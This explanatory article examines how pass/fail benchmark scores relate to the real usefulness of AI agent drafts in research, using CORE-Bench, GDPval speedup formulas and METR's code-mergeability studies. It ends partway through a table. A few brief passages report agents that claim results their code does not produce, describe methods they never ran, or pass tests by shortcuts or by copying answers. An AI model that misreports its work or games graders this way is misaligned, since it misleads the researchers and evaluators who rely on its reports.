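# Pass/fail scores and the usefulness of AI drafts in research work

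## What a pass/fail score records, and what a researcher does with a draft

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, without a person guiding it. Developers and independent evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a procedure for judging attempts. Many benchmarks for programming and research mark each attempt as a pass or a fail and report the pass rate. Researchers use the same agents to write code, rerun experiments, attempt proofs and write up results, then decide what to keep. An attempt that fails a benchmark's test may still save a researcher hours, and one that passes may need heavy rework, so the pass rate is an uncertain guide to how much agents speed up research.

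Suppose a researcher asks an agent to reproduce a table from a machine learning paper. The agent downloads the code, finds compatible versions of the software libraries, fixes a script that no longer runs, and produces the table with one wrong number. An automatic check compares the table with the published one and records a fail, but the researcher still has a working copy of the experiment with one bug to find.

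In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun the code to recover a stated result. One task, from a drug study, was to report the area under a precision-recall curve, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a method picks out true matches. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 computed all four of the study's values but reported the wrong one. On another task, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fixed the bug that was crashing the program and computed the correct value, but the 45-minute limit expired before it submitted an answer. Both attempts count as fails, as would an attempt that never got the software installed.

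The same study sorted 56 failures by cause. In 18, the agent reported the wrong quantity or miscalculated the right one. In 14, it kept trying fixes until time ran out, and in six it could not install the software the code depended on. These proportions may not be typical, because 14 of the 18 failures in the first group came from a single scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step).

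### Why evaluators score pass or fail

A draft is whatever an agent hands over at the end of an attempt, such as code, a table of results, a proof or a report. A grader scores the draft, and may be a set of tests, a human expert or another AI model. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader marks as successful. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, says that "an agent" in a test always means a model and its scaffold together. A pass rate therefore depends on both. In the CORE-Bench study, GPT-5.4 passed 51.3% of tasks in one scaffold and 94.9% in another.

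SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, shows how a typical grader works. The agent receives a problem reported in a popular Python project and writes a change to the code. The grader then runs the project's tests, and the draft passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no other test breaks.

The most obvious reason to score this way is that it takes little work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, explains in its *Research Update* on scoring methods that evaluators can reuse such tests on every new system, that the tests run quickly, and that nobody has to read the drafts. Anthropic lists objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of graders written in code, and advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task. Pass/fail scoring also avoids arguments over whether a half-finished reproduction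 is worth 40% or 70%.

Passes and fails are also easy to average. An agent that passes 35 of CORE-Bench's 39 revised tasks has a pass rate of 89.7%, with a standard error of about five percentage points by the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n). The evaluator can pool tasks from medicine and computer science without deciding how partial progress in one compares with partial progress in the other.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 82 tasks that a research intern might get, such as checking a results table against experiment logs. It uses pass/fail for its main results because this leaves agents free to find their own route. A grader that awards points for intermediate steps can penalise a valid approach that the test writer did not foresee, and it can reward an attempt that looks reasonable but never reaches a correct result. Anyone who proposes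 partial credit (any score that can fall between complete failure and complete success) needs to address both problems.

In Wang and colleagues' own data, the single pass/fail mark also leaves out how many checks a failed draft passed. Most of their graders consist of several separate checks, about six per task on average, and a draft must pass all of them. Failed drafts still passed between 52% and 66% of the checks, depending on the agent, which leaves two or three missed checks per failed task. They conclude that a fail "carries very different information across agents".

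Passing 66% of the checks, though, doesn't mean doing 66% of the work. One of the tasks asks the agent to review a manuscript with fabricated experimental data, where the sign of fabrication is that the trailing decimal digits of the results are all identical. One agent made many reasonable smaller criticisms but missed the fabrication. Its review would have served a journal editor badly, however many checks it passed.

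*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a passing score also doesn't show whether the agent reached the correct answer by a shortcut or caused harm along the way.

### Passing a test and being useful

A draft may or may not help a researcher, whether it passes or fails, which gives four combinations. The two in which it fails need some explanation.

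*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how the mathematician Marc Lackenby used a system of AI agents to work on several questions in group theory and topology. The system's earliest output was a proof it had labelled as wrong, because a reviewer agent had correctly identified a flaw in another agent's argument. Lackenby read the proof anyway, found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and realised he knew how to fill the gap. He explained how, and the system wrote a complete and correct proof.

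*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes how two researchers, David Africa and Viet Nguyen, reviewed two machine learning papers written by agents. On the six-point scale used by the field's conferences, one paper scored 2 ("Reject") and the other 1 ("Strong Reject"). The reviewers found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing nearly impenetrable. Nguyen could not quickly separate "what is noise and what is important". A negative result might have been worth salvaging, but the agent concluded that no signal could work after a few had failed, which was too little evidence.

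| | Useful to the researcher | Not useful to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | An agent traces a crash to a limit on the length of a file path, changes one setting, and reruns the paper's code to get the right value (Nadgir and colleagues) | A task asks for the label of the blue line in a plot, and an agent can guess it from the plotting library's default colours without reproducing anything (Nadgir and colleagues) |
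| **Failed** | A proof has a real gap, and a mathematician sees how to fill it (*AI co-mathematician*) | Expert reviewers reject an agent's paper and cannot easily tell what it found (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) |

The blue line is an example of a false pass, a draft that the grader accepts but the person who needs the work would not. Someone who wants to know whether a paper's code still produces its results learns nothing from a lucky guess about colours. The problem was common in the earlier version of CORE-Bench, where Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks whose answers an agent could copy from files already in the folder, with little or no computation.

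Two kinds of failed draft can still be useful. A false fail is a draft that the grader wrongly rejects, since the person who needs the work would accept it as it is. A useful failure is a draft that the grader correctly rejects for falling short of the standard, but that a person can turn into finished work faster than by starting from nothing.

The drug-study task can produce both useful failures and false fails. The agent that chose the wrong one of four values produced a useful failure. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 computed the correct value, 0.4929241, but submitted 0.493, the rounded value in the legend of the paper's plot. A grader that required the longer number would have produced a false fail, and Nadgir and colleagues changed their grader to accept either number.

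Evaluators can remove false fails by fixing the grader, which can raise scores a lot. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench under a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the grading and several ambiguous tasks, and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. An unknown part of that 53-point rise came from the new scaffold, so the rise does not measure false fails alone. Useful failures will and should still fail under a corrected grader, because the work is unfinished.

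Whether a missing or inadequate file matters sometimes depends on who needs the work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems, and 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of required files, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments ran. The lack of such a plan may not matter to a colleague who only wants the code, but it will matter a good deal to a journal reader who suspects that the hypothesis came after the results.

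### Accept, repair, take parts or discard

A researcher can accept a draft as it stands or repair it, either by hand or by telling an agent what to fix, as Lackenby did. They can also reuse parts or ideas from it, for instance by keeping the working software environment from a failed reproduction and writing a new analysis. Or they can discard it and lose the time they spent reading it. How much time each option saves depends on how long the draft takes to judge and repair, compared with doing the task from scratch.

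The grader's verdict doesn't show which option is best. In a small trial, Nadgir and colleagues had five people reproduce published results with and without an agent. After each of the 25 sessions with an agent, they asked the participant where it had added value. Participants mentioned setting up the software environment every time, and that setup remains usable when the final number is wrong.

Evidence on what people choose to do with AI drafts comes mainly from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the saved versions of the developers' projects, and developers deleted about 30%. In half of all exchanges, developers corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it. These developers had volunteered to have their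 sessions logged and are probably more enthusiastic than most. The figures for kept and deleted code count lines, so one draft can be partly kept and partly deleted, and a developer may have spent a long time checking a line before keeping it.

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), based on 53,600 edits, found a sharper split, with developers tending either to keep a suggestion with few changes or to remove it altogether. The suggestions were code completions, the short passages that an editor offers while someone types. Little is lost when a completion is thrown away, but a research draft can hold a day's worth of setup and analysis, so the middle options of repairing it or taking parts probably matter more in research than they do for completions.

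All four options assume that the researcher knows what is wrong with the draft. In the example of the reproduced table, the published numbers reveal the error. In new research there is no published answer, and no grader has marked the draft. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), an account of one mathematical project, describes an AI model that derived an error bound by treating a function's second derivative as a constant, without stating that assumption. The argument looked convincing, and only a detailed check revealed the mistake.

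Reading the draft alone may not be enough. An agent can report a result that its code does not produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran, as *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents. A reader can detect this only by comparing the report with the code and the logs. *Atlas* (2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or almost daily. The interviewees had trouble seeing how an agent's output advanced their research goal, and had to reconstruct after the run how its choices related to that goal.

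*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven AI-generated mathematics preprints that OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, and the main conclusions survived revision. A grader that required error-free proofs would have failed all eleven preprints, although mathematicians would still have wanted to read them.

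The measure that matters to a research team is uplift, the gain in speed or quality when people work with AI rather than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute has also used the word for the help AI might give people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. The paper describes how to measure uplift in the first sense by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, then comparing the outcomes. A benchmark scores drafts without anyone having to use them.

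Trials of this kind need participants and many hours of their time, whereas a grader can score a new agent with no human effort, so it would be convenient to estimate uplift from a benchmark. If two agents each pass half their tasks, they have the same pass rate, but a researcher would much prefer the one whose failed attempts are nearly complete to the one whose failed papers nobody can follow. It is unclear which score, if any, shows how much faster research goes when people receive these drafts.

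## How much time a draft saves or costs

Whether a draft saves time depends on how long it takes to produce and read, how often it is good enough to use, and how long the work would take without it. OpenAI combined these quantities in a formula for its own models in the appendix of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark of professional tasks. The formula assigns no value to rejected drafts, but adding one term would account for those that a person can repair.

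GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote for a prospective client. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts compared unlabelled AI drafts with a professional's work and said which was better. Most of these tasks are not scientific research, but calculating the time a draft saves or costs requires only three durations and an acceptance rate, so the same calculation applies to any work that one person can review.

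### One attempt

The account uses four quantities:

- Unaided time (H) is how long the expert takes without AI. It averaged 404 minutes across the 220 tasks.
- Review time (R) is how long the expert spends judging a draft. It averaged 109 minutes.
- Generation time (M) is how long the model takes to produce a draft, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.
- The acceptance rate (w) is the share of drafts that the expert uses. The paper takes this to be the share of comparisons that the model won, 39% for GPT-5.

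The expert asks for one draft, reads it, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task by hand. Generation and review happen every time. The work by hand happens only after a rejection, which has probability 1 − w. The average time is therefore:

T₁ = M + R + (1 − w)H

With GPT-5, the task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The speedup is the unaided time divided by the time with the model, here 404/360, or 1.12. The expert saves about 44 minutes on a task that takes nearly seven hours unaided.

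Without review and rework, GPT-5 looks 90 times faster than the expert, at 4.5 minutes against 404. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, that OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark used a figure of this kind, "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The expert's work costs 474 times as much as GPT-5's drafts, but only 1.18 times as much once the expert is paid to review the drafts and redo the failures.

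### Repeated attempts

Instead of doing the task by hand after one bad draft, the expert can ask for another. The first attempt always happens, the second happens only if the first draft fails, and the k-th happens only if all k − 1 earlier drafts fail, which has probability (1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹. Each attempt takes M + R. If all n drafts fail, the expert does the task by hand:

Tₙ = (M + R) × [1 + (1 − w) + … + (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹] + (1 − w)ⁿH

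The sum in square brackets is a geometric series equal to (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w, so:

Tₙ = (M + R)(1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿH

As n grows, (1 − w)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the average time approaches (M + R)/w. An expert who keeps asking until a draft is good enough needs 1/w drafts on average. For GPT-5, that is about 2.6 drafts at 113.5 minutes each, which takes 291 minutes in total and gives a speedup of 1.39. Much of the gain comes in the first few attempts, since a limit of two gives a speedup of 1.21 and a limit of three gives 1.28.

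Patwardhan and colleagues report these speedups for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Win rate | Ignoring review and rework | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A speedup below 1 is a slowdown. An expert who tries GPT-4o once spends about 464 minutes on average on a task that takes 404 minutes unaided, because each draft takes almost two hours to review and seven in eight fail. An expert who keeps requesting drafts from GPT-4o until one is acceptable reads eight on average and spends more than 14 hours. The models rank in the reverse order in the column that excludes review time, because GPT-4o produced drafts the fastest.

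### The break-even acceptance rate

One attempt saves time if M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H. Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives:

w > (M + R)/H

For GPT-5 the threshold win rate is 113.5/404, or 28%. The threshold is the same for repeated attempts, because (M + R)/w is less than H exactly when w is greater than (M + R)/H. Each further attempt saves time on average if the win rate is above the threshold, and adds to the loss if it is below. The model o4-mini saves very little time because its win rate, 29.1%, is only slightly above its threshold of 27.5%.

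How often an agent must succeed to save time depends on how long its draft takes to check compared with doing the work. A researcher may need a day to reproduce a published table but only minutes to compare an agent's numbers with the published ones, so even an agent that rarely succeeds is worth trying. If checking a proof takes half as long as writing one, the agent must succeed more than half the time.

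A small change in an agent or its user can completely change the best way to work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who chooses how often to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. The expected benefit is proportional to how often the worker delegates, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. If two workers differ slightly in how well they spot errors, one may therefore do the task by hand while the other hands it to AI.

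The models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and scores have risen a lot since. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its GDPval comparisons (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025) and that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). If H and R stay the same and generation time is negligible, an acceptance rate of 84.9% gives an average time of 170 minutes and a speedup of 2.4.

Models newer than GPT-5.5 are available, but not every leaderboard reports a number that can be used in the formula. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, an independent version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. These are Elo scores, which rank models by how often they beat one another. As Brand and Burnham note, this version does not compare the models' work with human work, so its scores cannot be converted into an acceptance rate.

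### Counting repairs

Patwardhan and colleagues call their first method "Try 1 time, then fix it", but in their formula the fix takes as long as doing the whole task. Under this formula, an expert who receives a 20-page report with one wrong table would need as much time to fix it as to write the report from scratch.

The repair share (f) corrects this. It is the human time needed to bring a draft up to standard after review, divided by unaided time. A repair share of 1 means that the draft saved nothing, and 0 means that nothing is left to do. The average time becomes:

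T = M + R + (1 − w)fH

GPT-5's speedup at different repair shares is:

| Repair share of failed drafts | Average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full redo) | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 237 minutes | 1.71 |
| 0 (no work left) | 113.5 minutes | 3.56 |

The unmeasured repair share matters more here than the difference between models. At a repair share of 0.5, even GPT-4o would have a speedup of 1.41, which is higher than GPT-5's speedup when failed drafts need a full redo. If a failed draft leaves less than about 72% of the work to do, a model with GPT-5's generation time saves the expert time even if every draft fails and the model scores zero on a pass/fail benchmark.

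GDPval did not measure repair time, so Lijo worked out the range of speedups consistent with its data. He assumed that repairing a failed draft could take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, and that the expert would accept at least every draft that beat a professional's work. GPT-5's speedup then lies between 1.12 and 3.56. OpenAI's one-attempt estimate is at the bottom of that range because it assumes that every failed draft needs a full redo.

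Huang and colleagues also assume in their main model that a worker who detects an error redoes the whole task. In an extension, the worker redoes only part of it. Researchers model repair more often than they measure it directly, though METR has estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each of 15 code changes written by an agent.

### The limit that review time sets

The upper end of Lijo's range doesn't depend on how good the drafts are. If the expert reviews every draft, each task takes at least M + R even when every draft is perfect, so the speedup can't exceed H/(M + R), which is 3.56 for GPT-5. A model that produced perfect drafts instantly would reach 404/109, or 3.7.

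Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law in computer engineering, under which the part of a job you don't speed up limits the total gain. He also includes the time a person spends writing the request, which lowers the limit further.

As drafts improve, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time. With GPT-5 and a full redo for every failure, review takes 109 of 360 minutes, or 30%. At GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate, it takes 109 of 170 minutes, or 64%. Halving review time would then save almost as much as making every draft perfect.

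Running more agents at once doesn't raise the limit, because an expert who spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft can judge only about four in an eight-hour day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software teams, whose capacity to review code doesn't grow when agents write more of it. To go beyond a factor of 3.7, the expert must review faster or leave some drafts unread, and unread drafts can contain unnoticed errors.

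The limit also depends on what the expert does while the model generates the draft. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 produced its GDPval drafts more than 11 times faster than professionals, or in up to 37 minutes for a 404-minute task. The limit falls to 2.8 if the expert waits the full 37 minutes, but stays at 3.7 if they do other useful work in the meantime. This difference matters more in research, where an agent may run experiments overnight without taking any of the researcher's working time.

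### Two agents whose ranking reverses

Suppose two hypothetical agents have the same H, R and M as GPT-5. A researcher accepts half of agent A's drafts and has to redo the rest from scratch. The researcher accepts only 30% of agent B's drafts, but the rest are mostly sound, and finishing them takes 40% of the time the researcher would need to do the task unaided.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
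| Acceptance rate | 50% | 30% |
| Repair share of failed drafts | 1 | 0.4 |
| Generation and review | 113.5 minutes | 113.5 minutes |
| Average work after review | 202 minutes | 113 minutes |
| Average total | 316 minutes | 227 minutes |
| Speedup | 1.28 | 1.78 |

A benchmark that recorded only acceptance would put agent A 20 points ahead of agent B, although agent B saves its user about an hour and a half more per task. When review and generation times are equal, the ranking by time saved depends on (1 − w)f, the average share of the task left after review, which is 50% for agent A and 28% for agent B. If agent A's failures still needed a full redo, it would need an acceptance rate of 72% to match agent B on one attempt.

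Agent A's user could also reject a bad draft and ask for a new one. If each new draft has an independent 50% chance of success, repeated attempts take 113.5/0.5, or 227 minutes, on average, the same as with agent B. But the chances may not be independent, because an agent that misunderstands a task once may well misunderstand it again.

The repair share also determines how much time a higher acceptance rate saves. Each extra percentage point saves about four minutes per task if an expert fully redoes every failure, but only 1.6 minutes if repairs take 40% as long as a redo (a repair share of 0.4). Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five points by instructing it to check its formatting and correctness. By this estimate, the improvement saves about 20 minutes per task with full redos, or eight minutes at a repair share of 0.4.

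### Repair or redo

A researcher who rejects a draft can repair it or start again. Some drafts take longer to repair than the task would take from scratch, which means their repair share, f, is above 1. A researcher who recognises such a draft starts again, so the time spent after review is the smaller of fH and H.

If half of GPT-5's failed drafts needed 20% of unaided time to repair and the other half needed 160%, a researcher who repaired them all would spend an average of 90% of unaided time per failure, for an overall speedup of 1.20. Redoing all the failed tasks from scratch would give a speedup of 1.12. Repairing the drafts that need 20% and redoing the rest would take an average of 60% per failure and give a speedup of 1.55. Someone who saw only the 90% average would think the failed drafts were almost worthless, even though half of them were nearly finished.

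The researcher can make this choice only after reading the draft, so they spend the review time whichever option is better. A draft that is clearly hopeless on the first page takes little time to reject, but a plausible one with a flaw deep in the analysis can require a full review and then a full redo. The agent-written machine learning papers that reviewers rejected took a long time to read and contained little worth keeping.

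A researcher can also misjudge how much repair a draft needs. They may spend three hours on it before discovering that its basic method is unsound, and then do the task from scratch. Those three hours add to H, so the true speedup can fall below the bottom of Lijo's range, which assumes that dealing with a failed draft never takes longer than redoing the task.

A researcher can also ask for another draft instead of repairing the current one or redoing the work. With GPT-5's figures, asking until a draft is acceptable takes 291 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes for redoing the work. A repair is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than 291 minutes.

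### How well the inputs fit real work

GDPval's review time comes from graders, who ranked two or more drafts and wrote detailed reasons for their choices. An expert checking a single draft would not need to do this. But the graders could also see a professional's version alongside the model's, which makes omissions easier to spot, and they were not going to put their name to the result. The extra work would make grading slower than real review, while the other two differences would make it faster, and it's unclear which effect is larger. If real review took half as long, GPT-5's one-attempt speedup would be 1.32 and its limit 6.8. If it took 153 minutes instead of 109, there would be no time saving.

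The time the work takes without AI is also uncertain. The experts who wrote the tasks reported how long the work takes, and other experts checked their answers. The paper's time analysis uses an average of 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, but its summary of the same 220 tasks gives an average of 9.5 hours. If the average were 9.5 hours and the review time and win rate stayed the same, GPT-5's one-attempt speedup would be 1.24.

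When a draft fails, the formula also adds a full H to the review time, but an expert who has just spent two hours with the source files and the draft already knows the task and would probably finish it faster. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias against the model in repeated attempts, since a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. They also leave out the review that a professional's own work often gets. If a supervisor also spent 109 minutes reviewing every piece of human work, GPT-5's speedup on one attempt would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

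GDPval also favours the model by giving it a brief with all the context it needs and not counting the time spent writing that brief. An expert doing the task alone may already know much of this context. If writing it down took more than 44 minutes, GPT-5 would save no time in the one-attempt version. A shorter brief might take less time to write, but GPT-5's performance fell when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length.

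Winning in GDPval is also different from being acceptable. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to an experienced professional's work, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Winning drafts can still need work. OpenAI quotes a judge who praised an output for its professional layout, then mentioned "some minor errors to correct". Brand and Burnham add that little is known about whether the graders judged drafts as a paying customer would, or whether appearance swayed them.

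The estimated speedup also depends on whether a tie counts as acceptance. The paper defines its win rate as the share of drafts rated better than the human's, but OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5 are 35.5% for clear wins and 38.8% with ties included, so the 39% in the formula probably includes ties. The gap is much larger for GPT-5.2, which won 49.8% of comparisons outright and won or tied 70.9%. GPT-5.2's one-attempt speedup, ignoring generation time, is 1.30 if only wins count and 1.78 if ties also count.

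All these figures hold only if review catches every error that matters. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their estimate leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh the time saved on many ordinary tasks.

GDPval's tasks range from half an hour of work to 100 hours, and models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. The formula multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, so it understates the time spent redoing failed work if failures are concentrated in the longest tasks. For example, suppose one task takes 100 minutes and has a 58% acceptance rate, and another takes 708 minutes and has a 20% rate. Their averages are 404 minutes and 39%, the same as GPT-5's, but redoing the failures takes an average of 304 minutes per task, not the 246 the formula gives. Generation and review bring the total to 418 minutes,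 which is slightly slower than working without a draft, whereas the formula gives a 12% speedup.

Such differences affect the average time even more when the expert allows repeated attempts. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the rest, an expert who allowed one attempt would still average 360 minutes per task. A second attempt would never help, so allowing one would raise the average to 429 minutes, whereas the formula predicts 333.

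Whether AI appears to save time can depend on the choice of average. Lijo constructs a case in which AI makes the typical task 10.5% slower, measured by the geometric mean of the time ratios, but cuts total hours by 10.4%, because it helps most on long tasks. GDPval's speedup is a ratio of average times, so long tasks count for more. A lab that wants to know how many hours it will save needs that figure, but it could mislead a researcher with one short task.

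Differences between tasks can also help the user. Suppose an agent succeeds on 68% of attempts at half of a researcher's tasks and 10% at the other half, for an average of 39%, and each task takes the researcher 404 minutes unaided. If the researcher gives the agent every task, the speedup is 1.12, as before. If the researcher knows which half the agent usually fails and does those tasks alone, the speedup across all the work rises to 1.25.

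## Drafts that pass the test but cannot be used as they are

The time estimates for GDPval count an accepted draft as finished work, but a draft that passes a benchmark's tests may still need repair. METR has twice examined how often this happens in code that agents wrote for open-source projects. The maintainers of these projects decide which changes to add, and a draft is mergeable if it is good enough for them to add as it is.

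### Eighteen issues and no mergeable drafts

In August 2025, METR took 18 issues (bug reports or requests for new features) from two projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three came from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. Human developers had already resolved all 18, taking between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and scored its drafts with the tests the developers had written for their own solutions, which the agent could not see.

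The AI passed the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 drafts by hand, each written for a different issue, and looked for five kinds of problem. Four of the 15 had passed the tests and 11 had failed, but none could be merged as written.

| Problem | Drafts that failed the tests (11) | Drafts that passed the tests (4) |
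|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts of the code lack tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The two groups differ clearly only in the first row. In the other rows, the passing drafts did about as badly as the failing ones. With four drafts in the group, each draft accounts for 25 percentage points. Every draft had at least three of the five problems, and three drafts had all five.

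The tests covered only whether the code worked. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text at given positions without splitting a multi-character emoji. The developer's 26 tests call the function with inputs such as empty text and negative positions, then check what it returns. A draft with no documentation and no tests of its own could pass all 26.

METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each draft mergeable. The average was 42 minutes across all 15 drafts and 26 minutes for the four that had passed, none of which needed less than 15. The average for the 11 failing drafts follows from the totals:

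(15 × 42 − 4 × 26)/11 = 526/11 ≈ 48 minutes

The work took 78 minutes unaided. Repairing a draft took about 33% of that time if it passed and 61% if it failed, so a passing draft left 22 minutes less work than a failing one. The difference would be 78 minutes if passing drafts needed no repair and failing drafts had to be redone from scratch.

If passing drafts needed no more work and failing drafts saved none, the average work left per issue would be 11/15 × 78, or 57 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 42. Treating passes as finished overstates the agent's usefulness and treating failures as worthless understates it, but the second error is larger here. The drafts save time only if waiting for one and reviewing it takes less than 36 minutes, the difference between 78 and 42.

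METR describes these estimates as subjective and highly variable. Its staff made them by comparing each draft with the human solution, without asking the developers who had written that solution. The average for passing drafts is especially unreliable, because one draft that took an hour longer than expected would raise it from 26 to 41 minutes.

The standard was also demanding. Both projects have hundreds of contributors, who depend on thorough tests and consistent documentation. A researcher who wants a script for a single analysis may need neither and might use the three passing drafts whose core function was correct, in which case those drafts would not be false passes for that researcher.

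### Maintainers review 296 drafts

METR staff had judged the first set of drafts themselves. For a larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, a machine learning library; Sphinx, a documentation generator; and pytest, a testing tool. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI drafts for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The drafts came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

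The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. They could not run the projects' tests, so METR told them that the drafts had passed. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents, since all four passing drafts in the first study were missing tests.

Maintainers can disagree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its drafts accepted received an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human change passed the tests.

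After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the rate at which drafts passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The rates themselves follow from these two gaps. If a is the average pass rate and m is the share of issues on which maintainers accepted the draft, then:

a − m = 34.9 and a − m/0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives a pass rate of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. So roughly 60% of the passes were false according to the maintainers' actual decisions, or 42% after the adjustment.

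The adjusted figure is correct if maintainers reject a third of good changes by chance and never accept a bad one. If they also accept some bad changes by mistake, the figure is too high. The human changes had another advantage because their authors could usually revise them in response to comments before the projects merged them. The unadjusted rate is a better estimate of how often these projects would accept an agent's first draft.

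METR assumed that maintainers would reject any draft that failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 failing drafts covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which a valid fix had failed the tests. The drafts were not a random sample, but they suggest that SWE-bench Verified produces far more false passes than false fails.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether pytest's gap was larger because its tests leave more out or because its maintainer was stricter.

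The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some drafts did not fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of drafts that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many more drafts passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. A person repairing the drafts would probably notice this improvement, because tidying working code tends to be quicker than finding out why code doesn't work.

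To check whether the maintainers were just being fussy about details, METR also asked them how close each draft was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human changes averaged 90%. METR then counted a draft as successful if its maintainer rated it above 80%, as about 85% of the human changes were. The agents' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores.

Without the adjustment, the easier standard reduced the gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points. If maintainers rated every draft they accepted above 80%, the 11-point difference consists of drafts they rejected but considered nearly finished, or about a third of the rejected passes. The other two thirds needed more substantial work, though a progress rating is an opinion and does not measure the hours of work left.

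### Feedback and newer models

In both studies, agents had one attempt and no comments from a maintainer, whereas human contributors usually receive comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could resolve many of the problems, and does not present its results as a limit on what agents can do.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (November 2026) tested how well newer agents repair code when someone points out the faults. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 small code changes to ten open-source projects. Most broke a project rule that is not evident from the code, such as a requirement that every new command come with a test. Agents running three Claude models tried to repair each change five times without help and five times with findings from a commercial checker. The findings gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no solution. A run succeeded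 only if the agent removed every defect, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

| Model | Successful repairs, alone | Successful repairs, with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
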